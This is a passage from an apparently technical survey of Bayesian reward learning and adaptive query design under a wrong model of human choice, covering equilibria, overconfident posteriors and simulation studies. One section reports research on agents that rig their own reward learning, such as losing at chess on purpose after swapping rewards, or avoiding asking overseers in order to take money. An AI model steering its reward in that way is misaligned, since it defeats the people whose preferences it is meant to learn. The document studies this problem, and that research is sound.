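The adaptive learner's estimate is 26% too low. A fixed list of questions with a gap of 3 would make the estimate 52% too low. A fixed list of close calls, with a gap of 0.25, would produce a smaller error than either, but each answer would provide only about a fourteenth as much information under the model.

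The adaptive rule also has an advantage when there is more than one feature. Suppose the true weights on speed and quiet are 2 and 0.5, and each question varies only one of them. With a gap of 3 in every question, the estimates are 0.97 and 0.43, so speed seems to matter 2.2 times as much as quiet instead of four times. An adaptive learner that can find gaps of any size ends up asking about each feature at the same predicted probability, 91.7%. Both estimates are then 0.74 times the true weights, so their ratio is correct. A robot that uses the reward only to choose between routes would make the right choices, even though the weights are wrong.

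### A resting point that depends on itself

The learner's final estimate and its questions determine each other. Economists have studied the same circularity in people and firms that learn from the results of their own decisions. Esponda and Pouzo (2014), in *Berk-Nash Equilibrium*, gave a general definition of the points where such learning can settle. An agent is in Berk–Nash equilibrium if its actions are optimal given its beliefs, and its beliefs include only parameters that minimize the divergence, weighted by how often it takes each action. The name combines Berk's result with Nash equilibrium, which instead requires beliefs to be correct.

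In their example, a monopolist can charge a price of 2 or 10. Average sales are 34 at the low price and 2 at the high one. The monopolist assumes that average sales follow the line a − b × price, but considers only values of a from 33 to 40 and b from 3 to 3.5. The line through both points has a = 42 and b = 4, so the model is misspecified.

Suppose the monopolist always charges 2. The best fit is then a = 40 and b = 3, which predicts sales of 10 at the high price and revenue of 100, compared with 68 at the low price, so the monopolist wants to switch. If it always charges 10, every best-fitting line predicts more revenue at the low price. The only equilibrium is to charge 2 in 35 periods out of 36 and 10 in the other. The best fit is then a = 40 and b = 10/3, which predicts the same revenue from both prices, about 67. The low price actually brings in 68 and the high price only 20, but the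 monopolist keeps returning to the high price because its model can't represent the difference.

The gap of 1.63 and weight of 1.47 form a similar equilibrium, although the original definition doesn't quite cover them. Esponda and Pouzo assume that the agent wants a payoff that depends on its action and the result, but information gain also depends on what the agent already believes, and it is zero for every query once the agent is certain. Esponda and colleagues later allowed any rule that selects actions from beliefs and meets a mild continuity condition, which includes the rule "ask about a gap of 2.4 divided by the current estimate".

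The original definition applies more directly to a system that chooses options by how much it predicts people will like them, such as a recommender. A navigation system that always offered the two routes with the highest estimated rewards would learn only from those comparisons. The divergence gives no weight to queries that the learner never asks, so an equilibrium can also include badly wrong beliefs about how people would answer them, even when the model is correct. A learner that chooses queries for their information tends to return to whatever it is unsure about, but a system that chooses options by predicted approval has no reason to.

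### When learning settles and when it cycles

Esponda and Pouzo proved that every game of the kind they study has at least one Berk–Nash equilibrium, and that behaviour can converge only to an equilibrium. They also proved that behaviour can converge to any given equilibrium, but only for agents who consider just the current payoff and whose mistakes in choosing the best action fade with time. They left open when behaviour converges for agents who always choose the best action. The economist Yaw Nyarko had already published an example in 1991 in which the agent's actions never settle.

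Esponda and colleagues prove that beliefs about a single unknown parameter converge if every mix of actions has one best-fitting value, there are finitely many resting points, and the shape of the divergence meets a technical condition. The best fit can only move up or down a line, and its direction depends only on where it is, so it can't pass through the same place in both directions, as a cycle would require. The learner who asks about speed has one unknown parameter, so its beliefs will converge if it chooses from a finite list of gaps. If 1.63 isn't on the list, the learner may end up alternating between the gaps on either side of it.

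A learner that converges won't always converge to the same result. In another of their examples, the parameter lies between 0 and 1 and has resting points at 0, 1/3 and 2/3. The point at 1/3 is unstable, so a best fit slightly below it drifts down to 0 and one slightly above it drifts up to 2/3. A reward learner with this structure could reach either of two rewards for the same person, depending on its prior and on chance in the early answers.

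*Dynamics and Contracts for an Agent with Misspecified Beliefs* (2024) proves a convergence result for agents with only two actions. Under two general assumptions, the share of time the agent spends on each action converges to a Berk–Nash equilibrium, even if the possible beliefs have no particular structure. The agent may still keep switching between the two actions forever.

With three actions, the shares themselves can cycle. Esponda and colleagues describe an agent that doesn't realise its actions affect the results. Its best-fitting belief matches the mix of its past actions, and its rule is such that taking any one action often enough leads it to switch to the next, in a circle. Taking each action a third of the time is the only equilibrium, but any small departure from it grows, and the shares circle around it forever. Each lap takes longer than the last because the shares are averages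 over an ever longer history, so an observer who watched only part of a lap could easily mistake this for convergence.

The rule in this example is arbitrary and serves no goal, so the example proves that cycles are possible but not how common they are. A reward learner with several weights and many possible queries has no general guarantee against cycles. According to *Information and Learning in Economic Theory* (2022), though, the stable outcomes of many learning processes of this type are Berk–Nash equilibria or a subset of them.

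Later work has narrowed that subset. Drew Fudenberg, Giacomo Lanzani and Philipp Strack showed in 2021 that learning can end only at equilibria that meet a stricter condition, which they call uniform. *Singular Equilibrium and Selection of Narratives* (2026) shows that when parameters vary continuously, the final action must also be optimal for some belief confined to a particular part of the best-fitting set. This extra condition matters when several parameters fit equally well, as they do when a learner has stopped asking about one of the features.

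## How confident the posterior becomes under a wrong choice model

A learner with a wrong choice model can settle on the wrong weights, and it will usually be very confident in them. In the models that reward learners use, the width of the posterior depends mostly on which questions the learner asked and how many, while the answers mainly determine where the posterior is centered.

### Why surprising answers don't widen the posterior

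Suppose a person rates the same route 100 times, and the learner assumes that each rating equals θ plus an independent normal error with variance 1. With a standard normal prior, the final posterior standard deviation is 0.10. It would also be 0.10 if the ratings swung between −10 and 10, although errors with variance 1 almost never produce such ratings. Sloman and colleagues show that, for linear regression with a fixed noise level, the formula that updates the posterior covariance includes the query and the assumed noise but not the answer. An experimenter could therefore calculate the final standard deviation before collecting any ratings.

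The Bradley–Terry model behaves almost the same way. For a question with a gap g in speed and a predicted probability s = σ(θg) for the faster route, the slope of the log-likelihood in θ depends on the answer, but its derivative is −g²s(1 − s) either way. Each question therefore adds the same curvature whichever answer comes back, and after n questions the posterior standard deviation is roughly

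1/√(n g² s(1 − s)).

The answers affect this formula only through the estimate of θ, which determines s. A hundred surprising answers change that estimate, but the learner doesn't treat them as evidence against its choice model, because it uses Bayes' rule only to compare values of θ.

### The width it has and the width it should have

Kleijn and van der Vaart (2012), in *The Bernstein-Von-Mises theorem under misspecification*, derived the general result for smooth models with finitely many parameters, a unique best-fitting value θ*, and a prior whose density is continuous and positive at θ*. As data accumulate, the posterior approaches a normal distribution centred on the maximum-likelihood estimate, with covariance V⁻¹/n. V is the curvature of the Kullback–Leibler divergence at θ*, which measures how quickly the fit gets worse as θ moves away from θ*. Their main theorem allows dependent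 observations, but they check its conditions in detail only for independent ones, so it applies only loosely to an adaptive learner.

The estimate itself varies from one set of answers to another, and V⁻¹/n need not describe that variation. Its covariance is approximately

V⁻¹ J V⁻¹ / n,

where J is the covariance of the score, the slope of the log-likelihood for a single answer. Statisticians call this the sandwich covariance, because J sits between two copies of V⁻¹. If the model is correct, J equals V and the sandwich reduces to V⁻¹/n. If the model is wrong, the two can differ, and a 95% credible interval (one that contains 95% of the posterior probability) need not contain θ* in 95% of repetitions.

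Kleijn and van der Vaart illustrate this with a model that assumes a variance of 1 when the true variance is σ². The posterior's 95% interval for the mean is ±1.96/√n, but it should be ±1.96σ/√n. The interval contains the mean only 67% of the time if the true standard deviation is 2, and 99.99% of the time if it is one half, so a wrong model can make a learner too cautious as well as too confident. *Misspecified Bernstein-Von Mises theorem for hierarchical models* (2023) reaches the same conclusion for hierarchical models, which pool many people's answers.

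*Risk of Bayesian Inference in Misspecified Models, and the Sandwich Covariance Matrix* (Müller, 2013) recommends replacing the posterior with a normal distribution that has the same centre and the sandwich covariance. It shows that in large samples this generally lowers the average loss from decisions about θ*. The correction changes only the posterior's width, so it is useful when θ* is what one wants to know. Economists call θ* the pseudo-true value, and *True and Pseudo-True Parameters* (2026) points out that guarantees about θ* don't establish how it relates to the quantity of interest. Halbert White, whose sandwich formula is now standard, wrote that the estimator "may or may not be consistent for particular parameters of interest".

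### A fault that 400 answers don't show

The person whose attention lapses 10% of the time, and who then chooses at random, has a true weight on speed of 2. The adaptive learner's estimate of that weight settles near 1.47, where the learner keeps asking about a gap of 1.63.

Suppose the learner has asked 400 questions with that gap. The model gives the faster route a 91.7% chance of being chosen, so each question contributes 1.63² × 0.917 × 0.083 = 0.20 to the curvature. The total is about 81, and the posterior standard deviation is 1/√81 = 0.11. The error is 2 − 1.47 = 0.53, nearly five times as large. With a flat prior, the learner gives weights of 2 or more a probability of about 1 in 70,000. Over many repetitions of the 400 questions, its 95% interval would contain the true weight about 2% of the time. Another 1,200 questions would halve the standard deviation and leave the error unchanged.

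The sandwich covariance doesn't help here. With a single gap, V is g²s(1 − s) and J is g²p(1 − p), where s is the predicted probability and p the true one. At the best fit s equals p, so J equals V and the sandwich also gives 0.11. That figure correctly describes how much the estimate would vary around 1.47.

A goodness-of-fit test can't detect the wrong choice model either. The log contains one proportion and the model has one free weight, so some weight fits whatever proportion the person produces. The early questions add little evidence. A learner that started at the true weight would first have asked about a gap of 1.2, where a weight of 1.47 predicts 85.4% and the true proportion is 87.5%. That difference would reach two standard errors only after about 1,100 questions with that gap, and the learner stops asking about it long before then.

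Catanach and Das (2023) warn of this general pattern in *Metrics for Bayesian Optimal Experiment Design under Model Misspecification*. A method that designs experiments using a wrong model can keep choosing similar designs and produce a poor dataset. They propose scoring an experiment by how well its data would separate the assumed model from an alternative. At a gap of 1.63, a person with weight 2 and lapses gives the same answers, on average, as a person with weight 1.47 and no lapses, so asking more questions at that gap cannot distinguish them.

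Now suppose the learner had instead asked half its questions with a gap of 1 and half with a gap of 3:

| | 400 questions with gap 1.63 | 200 with gap 1, 200 with gap 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Best-fitting weight | 1.47 | 1.19 |
| Error | 0.53 | 0.81 |
| Posterior standard deviation | 0.11 | 0.11 |
| Sandwich standard deviation | 0.11 | 0.13 |
| Faster route, predicted and true | 91.7% and 91.7% | 76.7% and 84.3% (gap 1); 97.3% and 94.8% (gap 3) |
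| Chance that a 5% test of fit finds the fault | No test possible | About 90% |

The spread-out questions give a worse estimate, but they also make the model's misfit detectable. The person is more reliable on the small gap than the model predicts and less reliable on the large one, and no single weight can reproduce that pattern. The sandwich correction reflects the misfit only weakly, widening the 95% interval from ±0.21 to ±0.26. The interval's centre is 0.81 too low, so an analyst who relied only on the correction would still be confidently wrong.

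### Assuming too reliable a person

Setting β too high in a choice model is like assuming too small a variance. As before, it causes trouble when the weights can't rescale to compensate. Suppose two candidate rewards start at even odds, and on each question one favours option A by d and the other favours option B by d. Each answer then shifts the log-odds between the candidates by βd. A learner that assumes β = 3 for a person with β = 1 triples every shift, which cubes the odds, so evidence that justifies odds of 4 to 1 produces odds of 64 to 1.

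This matters most for a learner that stops asking once its posterior reaches a threshold. At a posterior of 95%, the learner's odds are 19 to 1, but the correct odds are the cube root of that, about 2.7 to 1, or 73%. The learner therefore stops far too early, though it would usually still find the right reward if it kept asking, since the correct reward is among its candidates.

### Counting one opinion many times

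The product formula treats every answer as independent evidence. *Representative, Informative, and De-Amplifying* (Tang, Sloman and Kaski, 2026) lists correlated errors that the model ignores among the common causes of misspecification. Questioning one person repeatedly can easily produce such errors.

In the coffee example, a first choice of route A raises the probability of the speed reward to 77%, or odds of 3.3 to 1. If the robot asks the same question nine more times and the person repeats the answer they remember, the correct odds are still 3.3 to 1. But the learner multiplies by the same factor for each of the ten answers and arrives at odds of about 140,000 to 1. An adaptive learner near a resting point is vulnerable to this error because its questions become so alike that people can answer from habit.

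In the milder case, a company wants to know how often its users prefer short replies. It asks 40 people ten questions each and treats the results as 400 independent answers. If two answers from the same person have a correlation of 0.2, the variance of the average is 1 + 9 × 0.2 = 2.8 times what the company assumes, and its 95% interval contains the true figure only about 76% of the time.

The company's estimate was centred correctly and only its width was wrong. The sandwich covariance can correct the width, as long as the analyst adds up each person's scores first and computes J from the totals. This correction needs data from many people, because it depends on how much the totals vary between them. A robot learning only from its owner can't use it, since it has just one total.

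### Expecting information that never arrives

A wrong choice model can distort expected information gain in two ways. *Maximin Robust Bayesian Experimental Design* (Abdulsamad, Iqbal and colleagues, 2026) explains that the likelihood determines both the posterior the learner expects to reach and the answers it expects to receive. The criterion can therefore favour queries that look very informative under the model but yield less information than it predicts.

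Catanach and Das propose measuring the shortfall by judging the learner's change of belief from the viewpoint of someone with the correct model, averaged over the answers that model generates. The result can be negative, which means the prior was a better guide than the learner's posterior.

Catanach and Das apply their measure to a mass on a spring and an F-16 aircraft, but it works equally well on the first coffee question, in which route A is faster by 2 and route B is better on distance by 1. Half the people want speed, half want distance, and all of them answer with β = 1. A learner that knew this would gain 0.30 bits from the question. A learner that assumes β = 3 expects to gain 0.85 bits but, by their measure, loses 0.14. It usually moves in the right direction, but its rare large errors outweigh these small gains. About 12% of the people who want speed pick B anyway, and the learner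 then cuts the probability of the speed reward to 0.3% when it should be 14%.

The usual definition of information gain averages over a true θ, and *Gibbs optimal design of experiments* (2023) observes that this makes no sense when no such value exists. One could instead read the gain as information about the best-fitting value. But for an adaptive learner, that value moves as the mix of questions changes, so a narrower posterior may only mean that the learner has located a value determined by its own choice of questions.

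### Steering the result through the choice of questions

If the learner's choice model and prior are correct, the expected posterior equals the prior whatever rule selects the queries. If the choice model is wrong, the expected posterior still equals the prior under the learner's predicted answer probabilities, but not under the true ones.

With the same population and an assumed β of 3, the same learner expects the probability of the speed reward to average 50% after the first coffee question, while the observer calculates an average of 55%. If A is instead faster by 1 and B is better on distance by 2, the observer calculates 45%. Someone choosing between these questions would therefore ask the first to make the robot drive fast, or the second to make it keep its distance. In this example, the advantage of choosing the question fades as more questions are asked, because the true reward is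 on the learner's list of possible rewards.

When no weights fit the person, the advantage can be permanent. Suppose the person who sometimes flips a coin has a weight of 2 on speed and 0.5 on quiet, and each question varies only one of these features. An informed questioner asks 400 questions about speed with a gap of 10, and 400 about quiet with a gap of 2. Nearly all the mistakes at a gap of 10 are lapses, which pull the weight on speed down the most. Although the record is complete, every answer is genuine, and the learner applies Bayes' rule correctly, it ends up with a weight of 0.29 on speed and 0.44 on quiet. It is more than 99% sure that quiet matters more to the person, who in fact cares four times as much about speed.

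### Agents with a stake in what they learn

In *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online*, Armstrong, Leike and colleagues (2020) study an agent that learns its reward function while also trying to earn as much of that reward as possible. The agent therefore benefits if it learns a reward that is easy to satisfy.

Armstrong and colleagues' running example is a child who asks a parent which career to pursue and adopts whatever the parent says. Becoming a banker gives a reward of 10 and becoming a doctor gives 1. If the mother will certainly say banker and the father doctor, the child chooses a career by choosing whom to ask. They call this process riggable because the agent's actions change the reward it can expect to learn. They also define a stricter condition than unriggability, called uninfluenceability, under which the reward depends only on facts about the world and the agent only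 discovers them. The child's process is uninfluenceable if the parents always agree.

The stricter condition matters because a process can keep its averages fixed and still lead to very bad behavior. In another of their examples, a coin toss decides whether an agent plays white or black at chess, and the agent is normally rewarded if its own side wins. Before the toss, the agent can swap the rewards so that it is rewarded if the other side wins. The chance of being rewarded for a white win stays at one half, but the agent will make the swap because losing on purpose is much easier than winning.

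They also trained simple agents on a small grid with the two parents, some money and a stethoscope. When both parents would say "doctor", the standard agent learned never to ask them. It stayed undecided and took the money. It estimated its expected score at 4.9 points, but it scored −0.1 under the reward its mother would have named.

A Bayesian reward learner meets even the stricter condition by its own calculations, whether or not its choice model is right, because it treats θ as a fixed fact about the person and each answer as evidence about θ. But the coffee questions show that the same learner is riggable under the person's true answer probabilities. Armstrong and colleagues assume that the agent knows the relevant probabilities and has a stake in the outcome. Neither is true of a learner that selects queries by expected information gain, so if its questions push the reward in some direction,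 they do so by accident.

The two settings combine in a system that chooses the questions and is then scored by the reward that a separate, simpler model infers from the answers. Such a system might learn by trial and error that some kinds of comparison tend to precede higher scores, even without an explicit theory of human lapses.

Armstrong and colleagues show that any learning process can be made uninfluenceable by defining the reward as the one the agent would have learned under some fixed default behaviour. For instance, the child's reward could be whatever the mother would say, no matter which parent the child asks. For a reward learner, the default could be a fixed list of comparisons. The learner would then gain nothing by steering, but it could still underestimate the coin-flipper's weight on speed.

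## Simulated experiments with adaptive designs and wrong models

A fixed list of comparisons prevents steering, but the learner loses the speed of adaptive query selection. In *Asymptotic Theory of Information-Theoretic Experimental Design*, Paninski (2005) proved how much speed is lost when the model is correct. He compared a learner that always asks the query with the highest expected information gain to one that draws its queries at random from a fixed distribution.

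Under his conditions, both posteriors settle on the true θ and approach a normal distribution whose variance shrinks as 1/n. With one unknown parameter, each query adds precision equal to the average Fisher information over the queries for the random learner, and to the Fisher information of the best query for the adaptive one. The maximum is at least as large as the average, so in the long run the adaptive learner is at least as precise, and strictly more precise unless all the queries are equally informative. With several parameters, the same holds if precision is measured by the determinant of the covariance matrix, which is smaller when the posterior covers a smaller volume.

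For a person with a weight of 2 on speed whose attention never lapses, the best question has a gap of 1.2 between the routes and provides 0.11 units of Fisher information. Questions with gaps drawn uniformly between 0 and 6 provide 0.034 units on average, so the random learner needs about 3.2 times as many questions for the same precision.

Paninski assumes that some θ in a bounded set gives the true answer probabilities and that the prior has positive density around that θ. The answer probabilities must also change smoothly with θ, and for every wrong θ, some query must distinguish it from the right one.

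An adaptive learner can fail without these conditions even if its model is correct. In one of Paninski's examples, a person's answers switch from a coin flip to something more predictable at two unknown thresholds, one on the left of a scale and one on the right. The switch on the left is to more predictable answers than the switch on the right, so a question about the left threshold always has the higher expected gain, however well the learner already knows it, and the learner never asks about the right one. In another example, the learner can ask about an endless list of items with unrelated values. A new item always has a higher expected gain than one it has already asked about, so it never learns any value precisely. Random queries succeed in both cases. Paninski thinks the examples may matter more to mathematicians than to experimenters, and suggests that occasional random queries would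 probably solve the problem.

### A good design for the wrong line

When the model is wrong, the most precise design can also be one of the most biased. Sloman and colleagues trace the regression version of this result to George Box and Norman Draper's 1959 paper, *A Basis for the Selection of a Response Surface Design*.

Suppose the true function is y = x², all values of x between −1 and 1 matter equally, and the learner fits a straight line. If the true function were a line, the best design would put half the queries at each end, which makes the variance of the slope estimate a third of what evenly spread queries would give. But x² is 1 at both ends, so with this design the learner fits a flat line at height 1, while the best line is flat at height 1/3. The fitted line's average squared error is 0.53, six times the best line's 0.09.

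A learner that maximises expected information gain chooses these same queries. For a regression with known noise, Sloman and colleagues derive the gain from asking about x as

½ log(σ² + φ(x)ᵀ S φ(x)) − log σ,

where φ(x) lists the powers of x in the model, S is the current posterior covariance and σ is the assumed standard deviation of the noise. For a straight line, this is always largest at one end of the range. Since S doesn't depend on the answers in such a regression, neither does the gain, and the learner could write out its whole list of queries in advance. A fixed list with those queries would produce the same bias. In this setting, the harm comes entirely from where the queries lie, and adapting to the answers plays no part in it.

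### Three findings from regression

Sloman and colleagues simulated 1,000 experiments of 100 queries each. The true function was a quadratic with random coefficients, and the target distribution was uniform between 0 and 100. They scored each learner by the average negative log-likelihood of new observations from that distribution, so lower scores are better.

When the learner fitted a quadratic or a cubic, adaptive queries lowered the score faster than random ones, and both ended at the same level. When it fitted a straight line, adaptive queries led to a worse score than random ones, and the difference remained after 100 queries. An overly flexible model did not cause this harm, because it still allowed the true curve.

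They also found that the gap grew with the degree of misspecification, measured as the divergence between the truth and the best-fitting model over the target distribution. It grew because a worse model predicts more poorly where the learner has made few queries. They had instead expected it to grow because a learner with a worse model would be more mistaken about which queries were informative. That can't explain the result, because every simulated truth in a given test received the same distribution of queries.

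In the remaining test, the true noise stayed at 100 but the learner assumed it was 1,000. The gap between adaptive and random queries disappeared.

### What assuming more noise changes

The assumed noise affects which queries the learner picks, so the gap might have shrunk because the new queries were better. It might also have shrunk because the noisier model works better with the old queries. Sloman and colleagues separated these explanations by giving the noisier model the queries chosen under the original assumption. The gap shrank by almost the same amount, so the change in queries had contributed very little.

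Their explanation is that a noisier model is less misspecified because its wider predictions overlap more with the truth. They report that the largest divergence in their simulations fell from 4.44 to 1.85.

Some arithmetic suggests a less encouraging reading. An error in the predicted curve adds its average square divided by 2σ² to the divergence. Raising σ from 100 to 1,000 therefore divides that part by 100, reducing it from 4.44 to 0.04. The other 1.81 comes from assuming ten times too much noise (ln 10 − 0.5 + 0.005) and would remain even if the predicted curve were perfect. So assuming more noise improved the model only for truths whose divergence had been above about 1.8, and made it worse for all the others.

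The gap disappeared because both learners received the same penalty of 1.81 and the score now gave errors in the curve a hundredth of their former weight. The curve itself may have changed little, because with the same queries and a weak prior, the least-squares line is the same for any σ. Assuming more noise therefore makes the learner less confident in a wrong curve, which helps someone who relies on the stated probabilities but does much less for someone who needs the curve to be right. Sloman and colleagues also acknowledge that the learner can then conclude less from a limited number of answers.

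They repeated the test with yes-or-no answers, fitting a linear logistic model to data from a quadratic one. Adaptive queries did worse than random ones at all three assumed noise levels. The gap was smaller when the learner assumed more noise, but it never disappeared. One possible reason is that the weights in a logistic model can rescale to compensate.

### Two hundred gambles

The study closest to reward learning is a simulated preference experiment in the same paper. Each query offers a gamble that wins an amount G with probability p and otherwise loses an amount L, and the chooser either takes it or declines and gets nothing. The learner assumes a simple form of expected utility theory, in which the value of the gamble is

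p G^α − (1 − p) L^α,

and the probability of taking it is σ(ε × value). The only unknown is α, between 0 and 1, which sets how quickly extra money loses its appeal. The parameter ε plays the role of β.

The simulated choosers follow cumulative prospect theory, which describes such decisions better. They treat a probability p as if it were exp(−(−ln p)^γ) and multiply the value of losses by a factor Λ between 1 and 2. Sloman and colleagues set these parameters so that no value of α could reproduce the choices.

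Consider a chooser with α = 0.5, γ = 0.5 and Λ = 1.5, and two gambles decided by a fair coin:

| Gamble | Chance that this person takes it | Value of α that fits best |
|---|---|---|
| Win 20 or lose 10 | 47% | 0 |
| Win 10 or lose 20 | 18% | 0.70 |

The assumed model cannot represent a special dislike of losses. For the upper gamble, every allowed α predicts that the person will accept at least half the time, so the learner chooses the α whose prediction is closest to indifference. For the lower gamble, the learner fits the frequent refusals with a high α. The best-fitting α therefore varies across most of its range, depending on which gamble the learner asks about.

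The full experiment used 200 random gambles, which were also the target distribution, and ran 1,000 simulations of 100 questions each. When the choosers followed expected utility theory, adaptive queries reached the best achievable score faster than random ones. When they followed prospect theory, adaptive queries led to systematically worse predictions over the 200 gambles than random ones did. The gap again tended to grow with the degree of misspecification, though less consistently than in regression. Assuming a less reliable chooser, with ε = 0.1 instead of the true value of 1, reduced the harm here too.

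Unlike the regression learner, this one uses earlier answers to select its gambles. But the comparison with random queries can't separate the effect of adapting from the effect of asking an unrepresentative set of gambles. A third group that received the adaptive learner's gambles with fresh answers would have helped separate them, as it did in Hauser and Toubia's study of questionnaires. No people took part, so the experiment shows what happens to the learner if people follow prospect theory with these parameters. The three main results come from simulation, and Sloman and colleagues leave the general conditions for the bias to future theoretical work.

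### Splitting the error into three parts

Tang, Sloman and Kaski (2025), in *Generalization Analysis for Bayesian Optimal Experiment Design under Model Misspecification*, took up part of that theory. Let f* be the truth, f̄ the best predictor the model allows for the target distribution, and f̂ the predictor the learner ends up with. Writing f̂ − f* as (f̂ − f̄) + (f̄ − f*) and squaring gives

average (f̂ − f*)² = average (f̄ − f*)² + average (f̂ − f̄)² + 2 × average (f̄ − f*)(f̂ − f̄),

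where all the averages are over the target distribution. The first term is the error of the best available predictor, which no choice of queries can reduce. The second is the learner's distance from that predictor. If the two errors tend to point the same way, the last term is positive and the total is larger, which Tang and colleagues call error amplification. If they point in opposite directions, the last term is negative, and the result is de-amplification.

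An example with the person who flips a coin 10% of the time shows how a selected sample can partly offset the model's error. Suppose the robot's everyday decisions all involve a gap of 1 in speed, where this person chooses the faster route 84.3% of the time. The learner considers only two weights, 2 and 1.3. For these decisions, a weight of 2 predicts 88.1% and a weight of 1.3 predicts 78.6%, so 2 is the better choice. Questions with a gap of 1 would lead the learner to choose 2, but questions with a gap of 3 would lead it to choose 1.3.

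In squared percentage points, the first term is 3.8² = 14.5, the second is 9.5² = 90.2, and the last is 2 × 3.8 × (−9.5), or about −72. The total is 32.4, which gives an error of 5.7 points. The lapses make the best weight's prediction too high, and the badly chosen questions then lower it to below the true value. If the questions had raised the prediction by 9.5 points instead, the total would have been 177 and the error 13.3 points.

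The total can never fall below the first term, because f̄ is the best predictor the model allows. A sample that de-amplifies the error can therefore at most cancel the error added by its own distance from f̄. For many models, even that is impossible. If a model includes every weighted average of any two of its predictors, as a straight-line model does, the last term can't be negative. If it were, a small step from f̄ towards f̂ would improve on f̄, which is already the best. For regression the term is exactly zero.

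Tang and colleagues also prove an upper bound on the total error. It multiplies the effect of misspecification by the largest ratio between how common a query is in the target distribution and how common it is among the questions asked. If that ratio is ten, because one kind of query is ten times as common in use as among the questions asked, the bound is ten times as high as it would be if the frequencies matched. But the proof assumes that queries are drawn independently at random and that every query could be selected. A learner that asks only at the two ends of a range violates both assumptions. Tang and colleagues acknowledge that the ratio may not be a suitable measure for adaptive designs and that they don't know how tight the bound is.

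### A rule that looks for representative queries

The bound suggests keeping the log similar to the target distribution. Their selection rule scores each query by

expected information gain × (1 − λ × D_new / D_old),

where D_old is the distance between the queries asked so far and the target distribution, and D_new is the distance after adding the candidate. The setting λ determines how much representativeness counts. With λ = 1, a query that halves the distance keeps half its information gain, and one that leaves the distance unchanged scores zero. With λ = 0.25, the same two queries keep 87.5% and 75%, so information dominates.

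The version published in 2026 adds a filter meant to select de-amplifying queries, and Tang and colleagues call the result R-IDeA. Since nobody knows f̄, the filter uses a learned substitute. It keeps only queries for which the learner's prediction differs from the substitute's by at least a threshold τ. A theorem is supposed to guarantee that a large enough difference from f̄ identifies a de-amplifying query, but as printed it does not account for the direction of the difference. If the truth is 0, the best available prediction is −1 and the learner predicts 2, the difference of 3 can pass the test even though the product of the two errors is −3 and the theorem requires a positive product. A positive product is what helps in the bound, which averages over the questions asked. The filter is therefore a heuristic, and the case for it depends on the tests.

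The simplest test fits a straight line to y = 1 + 2x − 0.5x² plus noise, for x between −4 and 4, with ten queries and 20 repetitions. This is the earlier parabola on a larger scale. Without noise, a line fitted to queries at the two ends would have an average squared error of 34.1, compared with 5.7 for the best line. The other tests locate two signal sources from intensity measurements and estimate how a drug's concentration changes over 24 hours.

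| Test | Queries | What the model gets wrong | How R-IDeA compared |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quadratic curve | 10 | Assumes a straight line | Better than the rule without the filter at every τ tested |
| Curve with a cubic term | 10 | Assumes a straight line | Worse than random queries at λ = 0.25 |
| Two signal sources | 30 | Assumes a background a quarter as strong, and sources 2.5 times as strong, as the true ones | Better than standard adaptive queries, but worse than random ones at λ = 1 |
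| Drug concentration | 10 | Assumes two absorption rates instead of one | Best at λ = 1, but worse than random queries at λ = 0.25 |

When the model was correct, all the methods reached similar errors on the curve, though the rules that used information gain got there faster than random queries. When the model was wrong, standard adaptive queries did worse than random ones. Tang and colleagues also computed the ratio of each method's error on the curve to that of random queries. The ratio stayed above 1 for standard adaptive queries, varying widely between runs, and below 1 for R-IDeA, though it moved closer to 1 with the cubic term.

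These results support representative queries more clearly than they support the filter. In the two curve tests, the interaction term is zero over the target distribution, so any improvement must come from a fitted line closer to the best one. The filter may help with that, but not by making the errors cancel. The best settings also changed between tests. A λ of 1 worked best for the drug but did worse than random queries for the signal sources. Tang and colleagues have no method for choosing λ and τ, and it is hard to tell without knowing the truth whether the chosen settings do worse than random queries.

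### Other work on misspecified designs

*Robust Experimental Design via Generalised Bayesian Inference* (Barlas, Sloman and Kaski, 2025) simulated a similar search for two signal sources, but made the data wrong in a different way, by corrupting some measurements. Standard adaptive queries clustered around both sources and located them when the data were clean, but covered too little of the area and failed to locate them when the data were corrupted.

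They changed both the update and the choice of queries. Their learner replaces the likelihood with exp(−ω × loss), where the loss measures how badly a parameter value fits an answer and ω sets how much each answer counts. It uses the same quantity to compute expected information gain. In the example with corrupted data, this learner found both sources. Across their simulations, it performed about as well as the standard method when the model was correct and tended to do better when the model was wrong. They observe that Tang and colleagues' rule changes only the choice of queries and still uses the ordinary likelihood for the update.

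The simplest loss is the negative log-likelihood, and updating with it raises the likelihood to the power ω. In a regression with normal noise, this gives the same posterior as dividing the assumed noise variance by ω, so ω = 0.01 is equivalent to assuming a standard deviation ten times as large. Assuming more noise, as Sloman and colleagues did, is therefore a special case of this kind of update.

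*On the Misinformation in a Statistical Experiment* (2026) reaches the same conclusion from theory. When the model is correct, if one experiment's results are just a noisier version of another's, the less noisy experiment is at least as useful. The paper shows that this principle fails when the model is misspecified, and that the designs ranked as most informative can amplify bias and produce confident but wrong conclusions. Abdulsamad and colleagues call earlier designs that use loss-based updates ad hoc, and prefer to choose queries for the worst case among plausible models.

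Barlas and colleagues' main method is hard to apply to comparison questions. It gives less weight to measurements far from what the learner expected, and its loss depends on how the probability changes as the measurement varies continuously. A choice between two routes is not a measurement on a continuous scale. If a person picks the slower route because their attention lapsed, the log contains the same answer as if they preferred that route.

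## Experiments on reward learning with a wrong model of the human

A learner uses its choice model both to choose queries and to interpret answers, and a wrong model can do harm at either step. To find out which step matters more, Ghosal and colleagues gave a simulated robot the correct rationality parameter β for choosing queries, for interpreting answers, for both, or for neither.

### Right and wrong values of β at each step

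In Ghosal and colleagues' experiment, a robot has to learn how much a person likes each of four tile colours on a 10 × 10 grid, and it considers 1,000 candidate rewards. It can ask for a demonstration of a path across the grid, a comparison of two paths, or an emergency stop, in which the person decides where to halt a path the robot has planned. Each kind of feedback has its own β, because people may be better at judging paths than at steering. The robot always makes the query with the highest expected information gain. The researchers measured regret, which here is the share of the possible improvement over random behaviour that the robot misses when it acts on the learned reward.

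The more important step depended on which kinds of feedback were reliable:

| True β for demonstrations, comparisons and stops | Default β for all three | Where the correct β helped more |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1, 10 and 1 | 1 | Choosing queries |
| 1, 0.5 and 0.1 | 10 | Interpreting answers |

Their graphs show the regret of each combination. A small example with the same values of β but without the stops shows why the balance shifts.

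Suppose the coffee robot gives the speed reward and the distance reward even odds and may ask five questions. A comparison offers two options that differ by 0.5 in reward, and the two candidate rewards disagree about which is better. A demonstration, simplified here to a choice between two ways of carrying the cup, works the same way but with a difference of 1. Afterwards the robot can take the route that suits the likelier reward, which is worth 1 if that reward is right and −4 if it is wrong. It can also take a compromise worth 0.5 in either case, and it should do so unless it is more than 90% sure. The average shortfall from the best possible result of 1 is:

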